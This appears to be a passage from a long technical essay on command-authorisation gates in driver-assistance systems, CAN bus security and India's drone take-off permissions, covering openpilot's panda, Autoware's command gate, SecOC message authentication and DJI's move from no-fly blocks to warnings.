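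The separation has been useful because the planner has changed greatly. Earlier versions used a neural network to predict where a human would drive, and a hand-written optimiser turned the prediction into a feasible path. comma.ai later removed the steering optimiser from the car and kept it only for training the network. In 2025, *openpilot 0.10* dropped it from training too and used a learned world model to supervise the network instead. With *openpilot 0.11* in 2026, comma.ai began training the driving model entirely in a learned simulation. Nobody can inspect such a planner line by line, but the panda's requirements hardly changed, because a limit of 2 m/s² applies to the commanded acceleration however the planner calculated it.

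But the claim is too broad, partly because the panda doesn't identify which car it is in. In the example program in *Welcome to panda*, the connected computer selects the safety mode, and a wrong selection would apply the wrong car's rules. The released firmware at least lacks the mode that permits everything.

A bigger problem is that the steering limit protects only a driver who is watching. comma.ai's first principle is that the driver must always pay attention, which it enforces with a camera and a neural network on the driving computer. *Limitations* concedes that this system cannot always tell whether a driver is tired or inattentive. If it misses a driver who has fallen asleep, the panda will still keep every command within its limits, but those limits give the driver only 0.9 seconds to react. comma.ai can fairly claim that the driving network cannot exceed the panda's limits or override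 the brake pedal, but whether those limits are enough depends on the network that monitors the driver.

### Autoware's command gate

Autoware's gate, *vehicle_cmd_gate*, has a harder task because several parties may be entitled to drive. It receives commands from the autonomous driving software, an external operator and an emergency handler, and forwards one of them to the vehicle. A gate mode, set to automatic or external, selects either the software or the operator. An engage signal controls whether autonomous driving may begin, much as the cruise-control button does in openpilot.

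A remote operator's connection can drop at any moment, so Autoware's gate monitors heartbeats, regular messages that show the sender is still running. If the heartbeat for the external emergency stop is missing for longer than a set time, the gate treats this as an emergency. The check is on by default, and the gate won't start if the heartbeat channel is absent. With a half-second timeout, a vehicle at 50 km/h would travel about 7 m before the gate detected the loss. A shorter timeout allows faster detection but causes more emergency stops from brief network delays.

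After choosing a command, the gate applies limits to speed, acceleration, steering angle and the rates at which they change. Most of the limits vary with speed, and the gate interpolates between the values engineers have set. For example, if they allow 3 m/s² of sideways acceleration at 10 m/s and 2 m/s² at 20 m/s, the limit at 15 m/s is 2.5 m/s². Unlike the panda, the gate reduces an excessive command to the limit and sends it on. It also reports the change, because frequent reductions during autonomous driving point to a fault in the software that sends it commands.

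A second set of limits applies while the vehicle changes to autonomous driving. For example, a remote operator might have the wheels turned 5° to the left when the path calculated by the software requires 2° to the right. The two angles may both be safe, but an instant jump between them isn't, so the transition limits spread the change over time.

Here too, the limits can create hazards. Autoware warns that if engineers restrict sudden changes in acceleration too tightly at low speed, a vehicle will be slow to start and may roll backwards on a hill. The gate would then be holding back an authorised and necessary command.

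### A gate inside the driving software

The panda is a separate chip, while Autoware's gate is one of many packages in the driving software. Autoware's *Control component design* places the gate after the program that follows the planned path and before the interface to the vehicle. This position gives it information that the panda lacks, such as whether a command came from the planner, an operator or the emergency handler.

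The gate also runs on the same computer as the planner it checks, so if that computer freezes, both freeze. An attacker who takes over the operating system can change the gate's limits or switch it off. An attacker may also be able to bypass the gate without altering it, because it publishes its result on a named middleware channel. Unless the installer restricts who can write to that channel, another program can send the vehicle a command that the gate never checked. By Anderson's standards, the gate is neither tamper-proof nor always invoked until someone secures the system around it.

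The gate isn't small in practice either. The code that chooses and limits commands may be compact, but according to Autoware, the gate relies on a separate program, the operation mode transition manager, to handle changes in the engage state. That program decides whether it is safe to enter autonomous mode. If it decides wrongly, the gate will forward commands from a source that should not be driving.

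In Autoware, commands pass through more software after the gate. They are general, for example a target acceleration, because Autoware has to work on many kinds of vehicle. On a Lexus RX 450h, a converter then looks up the accelerator or brake pedal position that should produce this acceleration. If the lookup table is wrong, the gate can approve gentle braking but the converter can send the brakes a different command. In openpilot, the panda checks the final message sent to the car's network, so it has a chance to catch errors in openpilot's own conversion.

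Autoware's gate can still stop a bug in the planner from turning the wheels too fast, and it keeps two controllers from driving at once. But a vehicle maker that wanted protection against a compromised computer would need another gate outside that computer.

### When nobody can take over

comma.ai's design rests on the principle that in a level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". Level 2 is the industry's term for assistance that steers and controls speed under a driver's constant supervision. If the panda blocks a command, the driver is already there to steer.

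Even then, stopping the steering assistance is safe only if the driver reacts. At 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car needs a sideways acceleration of 25²/500 = 1.25 m/s² to follow the road. If the assistance stopped and the wheels straightened at once, the car would be about 0.6 m off its path after one second and 2.5 m off after two. In its 2018 requirements, comma.ai also covered this case, requiring at least one second before the car crossed a lane line.

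In a driverless car, nobody makes the correction. A gate that only dropped the planner's commands would leave a moving vehicle with no instructions, so it has to send a different command that somebody has authorised in advance. Autoware's newer command gate does this. It monitors every source for timeouts and generates its own stop command, which it uses if the selected source is unavailable. Installers have to switch this version on, because the older gate remains the default.

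Stopping is a reasonable fallback in a car park, but in the middle lane of a motorway it may be the most dangerous thing the car could do. Engineers call the state a driverless car should reach after a failure a minimal risk condition, and the way it gets there a minimal risk manoeuvre. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out two assumptions behind the usual choice of slowing down or stopping: that less movement means less risk, and that the surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary car. The second assumption is doubtful on a motorway. The hard shoulder is out of the main flow of traffic, but to reach it the car must keep steering, watch for other vehicles and perhaps change lanes, and it may have lost those abilities in the failure.

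A fixed stop command therefore isn't a minimal risk manoeuvre just because it stops the car. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a paper on remotely driven vehicles, reserves the term for a manoeuvre that takes the surroundings into account, and warns that even such a manoeuvre can be unsafe. By this definition, the stop command in Autoware's newer gate is a last resort. Autoware has a separate emergency handler for minimal risk manoeuvres, and the gate lets that handler's commands through.

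A stricter approach is to accept a command only if the car will still have a verified path to a safe state. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes systems that work this way. Suppose a car has a checked plan that ends on the hard shoulder. The planner proposes the next movement, and the checker looks for a new plan that begins with that movement and also ends in a safe stop. If it finds one, the car makes the movement and stores the new plan. Otherwise, the car follows the old plan, which is still valid. If the car starts from a safe standstill and repeats this check at every step, it always has a verified plan for stopping safely.

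The argument holds only if the predictions behind the plans are correct. According to the review, when other road users break the rules, the fail-safe manoeuvre might itself cause a collision. For example, a plan to pull onto the hard shoulder is no longer safe if a motorcyclist is illegally overtaking there. The gate also depends on the sensors and the software that checks the plans, so this approach has a far larger trusted base than the panda's comparison of a number with a limit.

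Stopping isn't always the best fallback even when the road behind is clear. The distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed, *v*²/(2*a*), but the distance it travels while moving sideways by a width *w* grows only in proportion to speed, *v*√(2*w*/*a*). With 8 m/s² of braking, 5 m/s² of sideways acceleration and an obstacle that requires a 2 m shift, the comparison is:

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to move 2 m sideways |
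|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6 m | 9 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 18 m |
| 30 m/s | 56 m | 27 m |

At motorway speed, swerving can avoid an obstacle that braking can't, if there is space beside it. A gate that capped sideways acceleration at 2.5 m/s² would increase the distance needed to swerve from 27 m to 38 m, and could prevent the only manoeuvre that would avoid a collision. Limits that suit normal driving may therefore be wrong in an emergency.

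The advantage also depends on the layout of the road. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) simulated a car at a T-junction 1,880 times, varying its speed, grip and time to collision. Stopping and steering through the junction were almost equally difficult, so an intermediate mode applied in only 1.9% of the feasible conditions. At that junction, permission to steer would rarely have helped a car that could no longer stop. The result may not hold on motorways, but it is a good reason to work out fallbacks for particular places.

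Any fallback needs permission to act that outlasts the planner's, which gives an attacker or a faulty component a new way to interfere with the car. Someone who can't steer a driverless car may still be able to stop it by blocking a heartbeat. If the car stops on a level crossing, it has to move again, but a gate that treats standing still as the safe state will block the command. Autoware's external mode is one solution, because it lets an operator take over and drive the car away. If a lost connection caused the stop, however, it must be restored first.

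### Commands within the limits

Neither gate can determine whether a permitted command is the right one. *Limitations* says that on a bend openpilot may fail to detect a car in the same lane and may accelerate to the set speed. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m apart, and the driver has set cruise control to 30 m/s. openpilot stops detecting the car in front and accelerates at 2 m/s². After five seconds it has reached the set speed and closed 25 m of the gap. Half a second later it hits the other car at a relative speed of 10 m/s (36 km/h).

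Every command was authorised and within the limits, so the panda did not block any of them. The design relies on the driver, who in this case has nearly five seconds to start braking hard. Such errors can occur without bad weather or an attacker. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulated openpilot in ordinary scenarios without any interference and found that it avoided accidents in most but failed to ensure safety in some.

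Autoware's gate would pass the same acceleration if the engineers had set its limit at 2 m/s² or more. Autoware also runs separate checks that might catch the mistake, including automatic emergency braking, a collision detector and a lane departure checker. But these checks detect a problem and report it to the rest of the system, which can then send an emergency command through the gate. The car then has to stop in the distance that remains.

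Neither gate checks the destination. A driverless taxi that takes its passenger smoothly to the wrong town, like the delivery robot that went to Room 103, breaks none of these limits. The panda also checks only the messages that openpilot sends through it, so a different device that gains access to the car's network can bypass the panda and send commands to the brakes or steering.

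## The 2015 Jeep recall and authenticated commands inside cars

An attacker can send commands to a car's brakes without plugging anything into the car. In July 2015 two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, wirelessly took partial control of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee while it was on the road. SecurityWeek reported that they could shut off the engine, disable the brakes and take over the infotainment system. *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) reported that they were miles away. Canadian Manufacturing's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles due to hacking vulnerability* noted that a driver could be helpless in such an attack.

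Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million American vehicles with similar radios. It knew of no injuries or accidents from such attacks. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) says that software flaws in the radio could give outsiders access to some of the vehicle's control systems. The company did not concede that this was a legal defect, and stressed that an attack required expert knowledge, physical access to one of the vehicles and a long time to write the code. That is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker may be able to reuse the code on other cars. *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), guidance from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, warns that unauthorised wireless access could spread rapidly to many vehicles.

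The mobile network operator remotely closed the radio's open port on 22 July, which ended long-range access, according to FCA US's account in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015). Access from within about 30 metres remained possible to the cars of the roughly 3% of owners who subscribed to a mobile hotspot. The block removed most of the risk within a day, but the permanent repair was a software update, which FCA US posted to owners on USB drives. The company's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) shows that 38% of the vehicles had been repaired by its October 2015 count. The figure reached 98.6% in July 2017, nearly two years after the block, according to its *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017).

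Both measures closed ways into the car. As the company describes them, neither changed what an attacker could do after getting in another way.

### Any unit can send any message

A modern car has dozens of electronic control units, small computers that each manage a function such as braking or steering. Many of them communicate over a CAN bus. Bosch introduced CAN in 1986, when car networks had no outside connections, according to *SoK* (Serag, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 150 papers on CAN security.

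Every unit on the bus receives every message. In *Replay-Protected Authenticated Encryption for CAN FD with Ascon-AEAD128 and Flash-Persisted Freshness*, Krishnamoorthy and Nandha (2026) explain that each message starts with an identifier for the message, not its sender. Normally only one unit sends each identifier, but the network doesn't enforce this. The checksum doesn't prevent forgery here, just as it doesn't prevent someone from forging the button presses that the panda reads. If the radio sends a well-formed brake request, the brake unit cannot detect that it came from the radio. NHTSA gives the example of a forged command that applies the brakes when neither the driver nor any safety system intended it.

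### Gateways

One preventive measure is to divide the car's network and connect the parts through a gateway, a unit that forwards only the messages on a list. Suppose the radio is on one network and the brakes and steering are on another. The radio needs the car's speed to adjust its volume, so the list allows speed messages to reach the radio's network. The list allows no brake requests from the radio's network, so the gateway drops any that a compromised radio sends. The gateway can do this without cryptography because it detects which wires each message arrives on.

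NHTSA recommends strict filtering of this kind between networks, and isolating wireless units from those that control braking, steering and propulsion. Its guidance is voluntary, whereas UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition of vehicle approval in many countries.

A gateway blocks messages by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, but it checks only those that cross between networks. A compromised unit on the same network as the brakes can reach them directly. Some brake and steering commands also have to pass through the gateway, for example if the driver-assistance computer has its own network, and the gateway then forwards forged commands along with genuine ones. An attacker might also alter the gateway's own software, as with the safety controllers in the TRITON attack.

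A gate can also sit at the sending end. Kurachi, Pyun and colleagues (2026), in *CAN Disabler*, modified the chip that connects a control unit to the bus so that it stops the unit from transmitting at an abnormal rate. This should prevent a unit from flooding the network, but a false brake request sent at the normal rate would presumably pass.

### Codes and counters

The other preventive answer lets the receiver check each message before acting on it. AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises car software, specifies a method called Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC). In the usual version, the sender and receiver share a secret key. According to AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication Protocol* (2024), the sender calculates

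code = first *n* bits of MAC(key, message identifier, command, counter)

where MAC, a message authentication code, is a function whose result nobody can feasibly calculate without the key. The sender transmits the command, the last few bits of the counter and the code, and then increases the counter by one. The receiver works out the full counter, calculates the code itself and compares the two. If they match, it passes the command on. Otherwise it discards the message.

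The counter stops an attacker from reusing a recording of a genuine command. Suppose each message carries only the last two decimal digits of its counter. The receiver has accepted message 5,317, and an attacker resends message 5,310, which carries the digits 10. Because counters only increase, the receiver takes the next number above 5,317 that ends in 10, which is 5,410. The code it computes for 5,410 doesn't match the recorded one, so it drops the message.

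Krishnamoorthy and Nandha built a receiver that works this way, with 16-bit counter endings, and tested it on a real bus. One unit sent another an engine torque command every 10 milliseconds. A separate adapter without the key recorded ten commands for 75% torque during a simulated motorway drive and resent them during simulated braking, when the correct value was 0%. An unprotected receiver acted on all ten, while the protected one rejected them and accepted all 32,978 genuine commands. This was a small bench test with both units on one chip, and the researchers tested altered messages only in simulation.

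SecOC also has options that remove this protection. One of AUTOSAR's three standard configurations uses no counter, so a recorded command stays valid for as long as the key does. This configuration is meant only for units that have no synchronised counter. Another setting can let through messages that failed the check. If a carmaker left this override active in production cars, the gate would not block any commands.

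### Guessing a code

An attacker without the key can still guess. A 24-bit code has 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible values, so each try succeeds with a probability of about 1 in 16.8 million. At 100 tries a second, with no lock-out after repeated failures, a success takes on average

16,777,216 / 100 ≈ 167,772 seconds ≈ 47 hours

An attacker could succeed sooner, but the chance of success in the first hour is only about 2%. AUTOSAR lets a receiver try several counter values before it discards a message. If it tries three, each forgery has three chances of being accepted, and the average time to success drops to about 16 hours.

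A successful guess gets only one forged command accepted. If the genuine sender transmits every 10 milliseconds, its next command replaces the forged one within that time. Even full braking at 8 m/s² for that long reduces the car's speed by only 0.08 m/s. A single forged message is more dangerous if it triggers something lasting, such as unlocking a door.

A lock-out would prevent guessing, but an attacker could then easily block genuine commands by sending wrong codes until the receiver stopped accepting any. A longer code avoids this problem. According to AUTOSAR, the US standards institute NIST considers 64 bits or more sufficient against guessing. The table assumes the same 100 tries a second. The two shorter codes come from SecOC configurations with counter endings of 8 and 4 bits. The two longer ones use 16-bit endings, as in Krishnamoorthy and Nandha's design.

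| Code length | Average time to a successful guess | Code plus counter ending | Left for the command in an 8-byte message | Left in a 64-byte message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 bits | 47 hours | 4 bytes | 4 bytes | 60 bytes |
| 28 bits | 31 days | 4 bytes | 4 bytes | 60 bytes |
| 64 bits | 5.8 billion years | 10 bytes | Does not fit | 54 bytes |
| 128 bits | About 10²⁹ years | 18 bytes | Does not fit | 46 bytes |

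Classic CAN messages carry at most 8 bytes, so SecOC's codes for them are short. AUTOSAR also allows the code to be sent in a separate message, but then every protected command takes two messages. CAN FD, a newer version of the network, carries up to 64 bytes per message, which leaves room for a full-length code.

The cryptography takes very little time, adding about 1.3 microseconds per message in simulations of Krishnamoorthy and Nandha's hardware. Sending the extra bytes takes much longer. An 8-byte command occupies their network for 154 microseconds without protection and 386 microseconds with it, because a protected message always has the full 64 bytes. The difference hardly matters for a single command, since a car at 30 m/s travels only 7 mm in the extra 232 microseconds. But 25 such commands, each sent 100 times a second, would take up about 38% of the network's time without protection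 and 96% with it.

### When the check blocks genuine commands

The counter also must not restart from zero after a power cut, because old recordings would become valid again. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha's units therefore store a ceiling in permanent memory before the counter reaches it, and continue from that ceiling after a restart. This blocks old messages, but if only the receiver restarts, it can also reject up to 1,536 genuine ones. At one message every 10 milliseconds, that is about 15 seconds of false denials, which is far too long for a brake unit on a motorway.

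Storing the ceiling more often reduces the loss. With blocks of 16 counter values instead of 1,024, the receiver would reject at most 24 messages, or about a quarter of a second's worth, but it would write to its memory 64 times as often. The researchers estimate that the memory lasts up to 8.3 years with the larger blocks at 100 messages a second. By the same arithmetic, the smaller blocks would wear it out in about 47 days. A carmaker would need more durable memory or a secure way for the two units to agree on a new counter value.

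An attacker can also stop genuine commands from arriving, for example by flooding the bus. Message authentication can keep a forged brake command from taking effect, but it does not ensure that the driver-assistance system's real command arrives. Serag and colleagues found several effective defences against forged or altered messages, but that availability, meaning that genuine messages get through, was the most exposed property and had attracted the least research. Of the defence papers they reviewed, 88 focused mainly on message integrity and only five mainly on availability. They also found that most of CAN's weaknesses come from causes it shares with newer car networks, so switching to one of those networks would not remove these weaknesses.

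### Intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system monitors the car's network and raises an alarm when the traffic looks abnormal. It takes up no space in messages and needs no shared keys, so it is easier to add to an existing network.

Detectors that rely on timing learn how often each message normally appears. If the brake unit usually receives a request every 10 milliseconds and an attacker inserts a forged one between each pair, the rate doubles, which is easy to notice. Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026), in *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, explain why masquerade attacks are harder to catch. The attacker silences the genuine sender and sends messages in its place, with the same identifier and timing. Because the timing looks normal, the detector has to examine the contents, for example by checking whether the reported speed fits the engine's torque. An attacker may still avoid detection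 by choosing plausible values. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (2026) points out that false messages from a compromised unit can look legitimate to the other units.

Published detection rates are a poor guide to performance in another car. Koltai and colleagues ran five kinds of detector on seven public datasets and found that performance could vary significantly between datasets. They left out another method after finding that two counts in its published results were apparently swapped, which inflated its scores. Its developers confirmed the inconsistency, but other researchers had already cited the paper widely.

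Detection often comes too late to prevent the physical action. Suppose a detector needs ten messages, sent 10 milliseconds apart, to recognise an attack. A car at motorway speed travels 3 m in that tenth of a second, and by then the steering unit has acted on the forged commands.

*SecCAN* (2025) describes an attack detector built into the chip that receives messages from the bus. It labels each message as benign or an attack after 36.5 microseconds. On a network running at 1 Mbit/s, the longest message takes another 0.9 microseconds to finish arriving. The receiver could therefore drop a message labelled as an attack before acting on it, which would turn the detector into a gate. But this gate would rely on a small neural network's estimate of what is normal, and its false alarms would block genuine commands. If the network carried 2,000 messages a second and the detector raised a false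 alarm on one in 10,000, the car would lose a genuine message every five seconds.

The two approaches work better together. SecOC has been able to report security events to the car's intrusion-detection manager since 2020, according to the change history of AUTOSAR's *Specification of Secure Onboard Communication* (2024). These reports are particularly useful against guessing. An attacker who needs 47 hours to guess a code produces millions of failed checks, so the car can raise an alarm long before a guess is likely to succeed, and the receiver doesn't need a lock-out.

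### A compromised unit with a valid key

SecOC checks that a command is authentic. It works as an authorisation gate only if the carmaker gives each unit keys only for the commands that unit may send. If the radio has no key for brake requests, the brake unit will reject any brake request the radio sends. But if an attacker takes over the driver-assistance computer, which needs that key for its normal work, the brake unit will carry out every brake request the attacker sends. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha explicitly exclude this case and assume that nobody can take over a unit or read its key.

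Shared keys make the problem worse. A receiver checks a code with the same key the sender used to create it, so any unit that can check brake requests can also forge them. If five units share a key, a valid code proves only that one of the five produced it. Digital signatures avoid this because the receiver checks them with a public key that cannot create them. However, AUTOSAR notes that a sender can shorten a code but not a signature. An Ed25519 signature, a common type, is 64 bytes long and would fill a CAN FD message.

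*VulCAN* (2017) was an early research design that tried to protect both the messages and the software that produces them, by combining message authentication with isolation and attestation. Hardware isolates the program that handles brake requests, and its key, from everything else on the same control unit, so an attacker who takes over the rest of the unit still cannot read the key. Attestation gives other units evidence that the isolated program is the original one. This makes the trusted base much smaller, because the brake unit no longer has to trust all the software on the sending unit. It still depends on the isolation hardware and on the protected program having no exploitable bugs.

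*VulCAN* stated that no practical solutions were then in use in cars, despite recent work on standards. Much of the later work has focused on protecting messages in transit. Krishnamoorthy and Nandha report that an industry group released a draft security standard, CANsec, in 2026, but it is for CAN XL, the generation after CAN FD.

An isolated program with a protected key can still send a harmful command if it receives false information. A false speed reading, like the one comma.ai's engineers tried in a Prius, could make a parking assistant turn the wheels sharply on a motorway. Its command would have a fresh counter value and a correct code made with the right key. To reject it, the steering unit would need a speed reading that the attacker cannot falsify.

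## Drone take-off permissions in India and DJI's flight-zone blocks

An authorisation gate can block a drone's take-off much more easily than a steering command on a motorway, because a drone on the ground is already in its safe state and nobody has to take over. In 2018 India legally required such a gate on almost every civilian drone, under a rule known as "No Permission, No Take-off". The Chinese manufacturer DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, used to block its drones from flying near airports and other sensitive sites, but it replaced these blocks with warnings in Europe and then, in January 2025, in the United States.

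### From flight request to take-off

India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), published *Requirements for Operation of Civil Remotely Piloted Aircraft System (RPAS)* in August 2018, and the rule took effect that December. It required operators to get permission through Digital Sky, a government web platform, before flying. Drones of 250 grams or less were exempt only if they stayed below 15 m and flew either in an enclosed space or where air traffic control provided no service. To register any other drone, the owner had to submit the manufacturer's certificate that the drone complied with the rule.

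The gate works as follows:

1. The operator requests a flight on Digital Sky, stating where and when the drone will fly.
2. Digital Sky issues a permission file and signs it with a private key.
3. The operator loads the file into the drone.
4. Before the motors arm, meaning before they can spin, a component called the registered flight module checks the signature and compares the file with the drone's identity, position and clock.
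5. If everything matches, the drone can take off. It logs the flight and signs the log with a key of its own.

The Quality Council of India's *NPNT Test Tool*, a guide to testing drones for compliance, includes a sample permission and uses the file formats from the DGCA's guidance manual. The sample names one drone and one operator, and allows ten take-offs within eight hours, up to 200 feet (61 m), inside a four-sided area of roughly 140 by 95 m. Editing the file to add an hour invalidates the signature, and a copy loaded into a second drone fails because the drone's identity doesn't match. The pilot and payload fields are unused in this test version, so the gate cannot check who is flying the drone or what it is carrying.

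Because the check runs on board, a drone with a permission already loaded can take off without a network connection. But a loaded permission is hard to revoke. If an operator downloads one at eight o'clock that is valid until eleven, and the police close the area at nine, the drone will still accept the file at ten unless it receives some other message. The sample file has no field for cancellation, and the compliance test doesn't cover it.

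### The compliance test

In the first part of the test, which involves no flying, the test software generates one valid permission file and five faulty ones. QCI's guide lists six possible faults: an invalid signature, the wrong drone, the wrong registration number, the wrong operator, a time window that excludes the present, and an area that excludes the drone's position. The drone must refuse each faulty file and report the right reason, and it must arm with the valid file. Because there are only five faulty files, a single run always leaves at least one of the six faults untested. The guide also doesn't list the case of a drone with no permission file, even though the rule is named after that situation.

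The tester then flies the drone four times: twice in a row within the permission, once outside the permitted area and once past the end time. The software verifies the drone's signature on each log and checks that the log of the second permitted flight contains a hash of the first log. A hash is a short value calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. If an operator deletes the record of Tuesday's flight, Wednesday's log will refer to a missing file. The guide includes a sample error report for a log that failed this check.

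These are sensible tests of how an intact drone handles its files, but they don't cover modified hardware or false satellite signals. An owner who replaces the flight controller may remove the gate with it. A transmitter that imitates satellite signals could make a drone beside a runway calculate a position in a field 20 km away, where its permission is valid. The trusted base also includes Digital Sky's signing key and everyone with access to it, because a drone will accept a false permission signed with that key.

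### Blocked on the ground, recorded in the air

The same fault has very different consequences before and after take-off:

| Fault | Before take-off | In flight |
|---|---|---|
| Drone is outside the permitted area | Motors must not arm | Drone must log the breach at least once a second |
| Time is outside the permitted window | Motors must not arm | Drone must log the breach at least once a second |

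In one of QCI's sample logs, the drone spends about 15 seconds outside its area and gets about 6 m beyond the first recorded breach before it comes back. In another, it lands 64 seconds after the first entry showing that its time has run out. The breach entries in that log stop after seven seconds, although the drone took another 58 seconds to land and its permission was still invalid. The logs contain times and positions but no commands, so an inspector can't tell from them whether the pilot or the drone's software ended the breach.

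A drone that prevented breaches would fail this test as written. To pass, the log of the third flight must contain an entry for leaving the area, and a drone that stopped by itself at the boundary would lack that entry. The log of the fourth flight must also show a landing after the permission has expired. In the air, then, the test checks for a truthful record of the violation, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's "compromise recording" again. If the drone hits a helicopter, that record is useful only to investigators.

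Applying the same refusal in flight could be dangerous. Ignoring air resistance, a drone whose motors stop at 61 m falls for about 3.5 seconds and hits the ground at 35 m/s (125 km/h). The 2018 rules therefore required most drones to have either an automatic system for ending the flight or a function that returns them to their starting point. They required geofencing only for flights in controlled airspace. The DGCA defined geofencing as a software feature that uses satellite positioning or radio tags to "define geographical boundaries", but did not specify what a drone must do on reaching one.

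A gate that enforced the time limit would have to act before the permission expired. If a drone is 600 m away and 50 m up, flies at 10 m/s and descends at 2 m/s, it needs 60 seconds to return and 25 more to land. If its permission ends at 11:00, it has to turn back by 10:58:35, or earlier if there is a headwind. The drone would have to repeat this calculation throughout the flight, as warehouse robots do with their stopping distances.

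### A requirement postponed

For more than a year after the rule took effect, no drone flew in compliance with it. Two Indian companies, Quidich Innovation Labs and Asteria Aerospace, made the first compliant flight in 2020 at Tumakuru, in southern India, as Ishwar reported in *No-permission, no-takeoff policy*. New rules in March 2021 kept the requirement for all but the smallest class of drone, according to Mondaq's *The Unmanned Aircraft System Rules 2021 Key Highlights and Summary*.

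DeshGujarat's *Govt of India announces Drone Rules 2021* (2021) reports that universities, start-ups and users found the March rules restrictive and complained of considerable paperwork. The 2018 rules already required the operator of a 5 kg survey drone to get a registration number, an operator's permit and permission from Digital Sky before flying outdoors. The operator then had to file a flight plan at least 24 hours ahead, obtain clearances from air traffic control and the air force, get a number from the flight information centre, and notify the local police in writing.

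The gate itself added little of this burden, because a drone can check a signature in a moment. Most of the delay came from the number of offices that had to agree before anyone could fly. India could in principle have kept the check on board and made the permissions quick and automatic. Manufacturers would still have had to build and certify a component for a single country, which is a real cost, particularly for a small company or a foreign one with few Indian customers.

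The government replaced the rules five months later. According to *The Drone Rules, 2021* (2022), a summary by the Ministry of Civil Aviation, the new system is based on trust and self-certification. It cut the number of forms from 25 to 5 and the maximum fine to 100,000 rupees. It also divided the airspace into zones. Operators need the central government's permission in red zones and air traffic control's permission in yellow zones, but none in green zones, which generally reach up to 120 m. The yellow zone around an airport now extends 12 km from the perimeter, down from 45 km. If the airport is treated as a point, this reduces the zone's area from about 6,400 to 450 square kilometres.

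The take-off gate became one of several features "to be notified in future", and the industry would have six months to comply once the government notified it. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review said no safety feature appeared to be mandatory at that point. They said the long list of features in earlier rules had worried the industry, but they read the specific mention of the take-off gate as a sign that the government meant to require it soon.

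The zones also changed what a gate would have to check. Under the 2018 rule, the drone needed only the permission file, because it was not to take off without one. If most flights need no permission, the drone needs an up-to-date map to determine whether it is in a green zone. The government can change that map at any time and tells operators to check the latest version before they fly. A drone with an outdated map could take off in a zone that has since turned red, or stay grounded in one that has turned green.

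### The 2025 draft bill

In September 2025 the Ministry of Civil Aviation proposed putting mandatory drone features into an act of parliament. Its *Draft Civil Drone (Promotion and Regulation) Bill, 2025* (2025) would forbid anyone to make, sell or operate a drone without "mandatory safety and security features", unless the drone is exempt. It would also forbid modifying, tampering with or impairing these features once they are part of a drone's certified design. The bill would not apply to the armed forces' drones.

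The bill defines security features as those that make a drone conspicuous and "ensure authorized manipulation" of it. The quoted phrase could mean a signed permission for each flight. It could arguably also mean just an encrypted radio link that only the owner's controller can use, a much weaker safeguard that would keep a hijacker from taking over the drone but would not stop the owner from flying it across a runway.

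The ban on tampering addresses a problem that the compliance test does not cover. If people weaken comma.ai's safety code, the company can only block them from its servers, whereas a state can prosecute them. But the ban doesn't make tampering harder, and the police would first have to find the drone and establish that someone had altered it.

Under the draft, the government would specify the features later by notification, so passing the bill would not by itself restore the take-off gate. The ministry gave the public two weeks to comment, until 30 September 2025. A year later, pilots were still expected to know the colour-coded zones themselves, according to NDTV's *Drones Are Everywhere Now* (2026). The government was also preparing a nationwide digital traffic system for low-flying drones, according to Herald Goa's *India Plans Digital Traffic System to Manage Drone Skies Below 1,000 Feet*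 (2026). Such a system can help keep drones apart, but a drone without a gate can still take off without its permission.

### Careless pilots and determined attackers

Neel Mehta, a co-founder of Asteria Aerospace, told Ishwar that the essential reason for the compliance mechanism was to curb flights without permission. Delhi's ban on drones from 2 to 16 August 2026, around Independence Day, illustrates the security argument. Mehta (2026), in *Delhi bans drones, other aerial platforms from August 2-16*, reported that violators would face criminal proceedings. But prosecution comes after the flight, and a drone can cross a parade ground in seconds. If every drone had a working gate, Digital Sky could keep drones on the ground in central Delhi by issuing no permissions there for those two weeks.

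But an attacker is the person least likely to use a drone that checks for permission, because anyone able to fit a drone with explosives can probably also build one without the check, using hobby parts and open-source flight software. The Delhi ban also covers paragliders and hot-air balloons, which have no flight computer to put a gate in.

The case for a gate is stronger where the pilot means no harm. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) reports that a man who was trying to film a church in Houston faces charges of flying a drone too close to a World Cup event. Blocking take-off would have prevented both the charges and the police work. A clear warning might have done the same, if he had read and followed it.

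### DJI's change from blocks to warnings

DJI began building no-fly zones into its drones more than a decade ago, without any law requiring it. In the most sensitive places, such as the approaches to major airports, a drone would not take off, and one flying in from outside would stop at the boundary. India's compliance test doesn't require this in-flight block. Someone with a legitimate reason to fly there could apply to DJI for an unlocking licence for a particular drone. The licence resembled India's permission file, except that a company issued it.

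In January 2024 DJI began replacing its flight blocks with warnings in Britain and parts of the European Union, and on 13 January 2025 it announced the same change for the United States. Its app now shows the official zones of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The former no-fly zones appear as "enhanced warning zones", where the pilot can acknowledge the warning and take off. DJI argued that the law makes the operator responsible, that the FAA doesn't require manufacturers to block flights, and that authorities can now also enforce the rules using Remote ID, a signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position.

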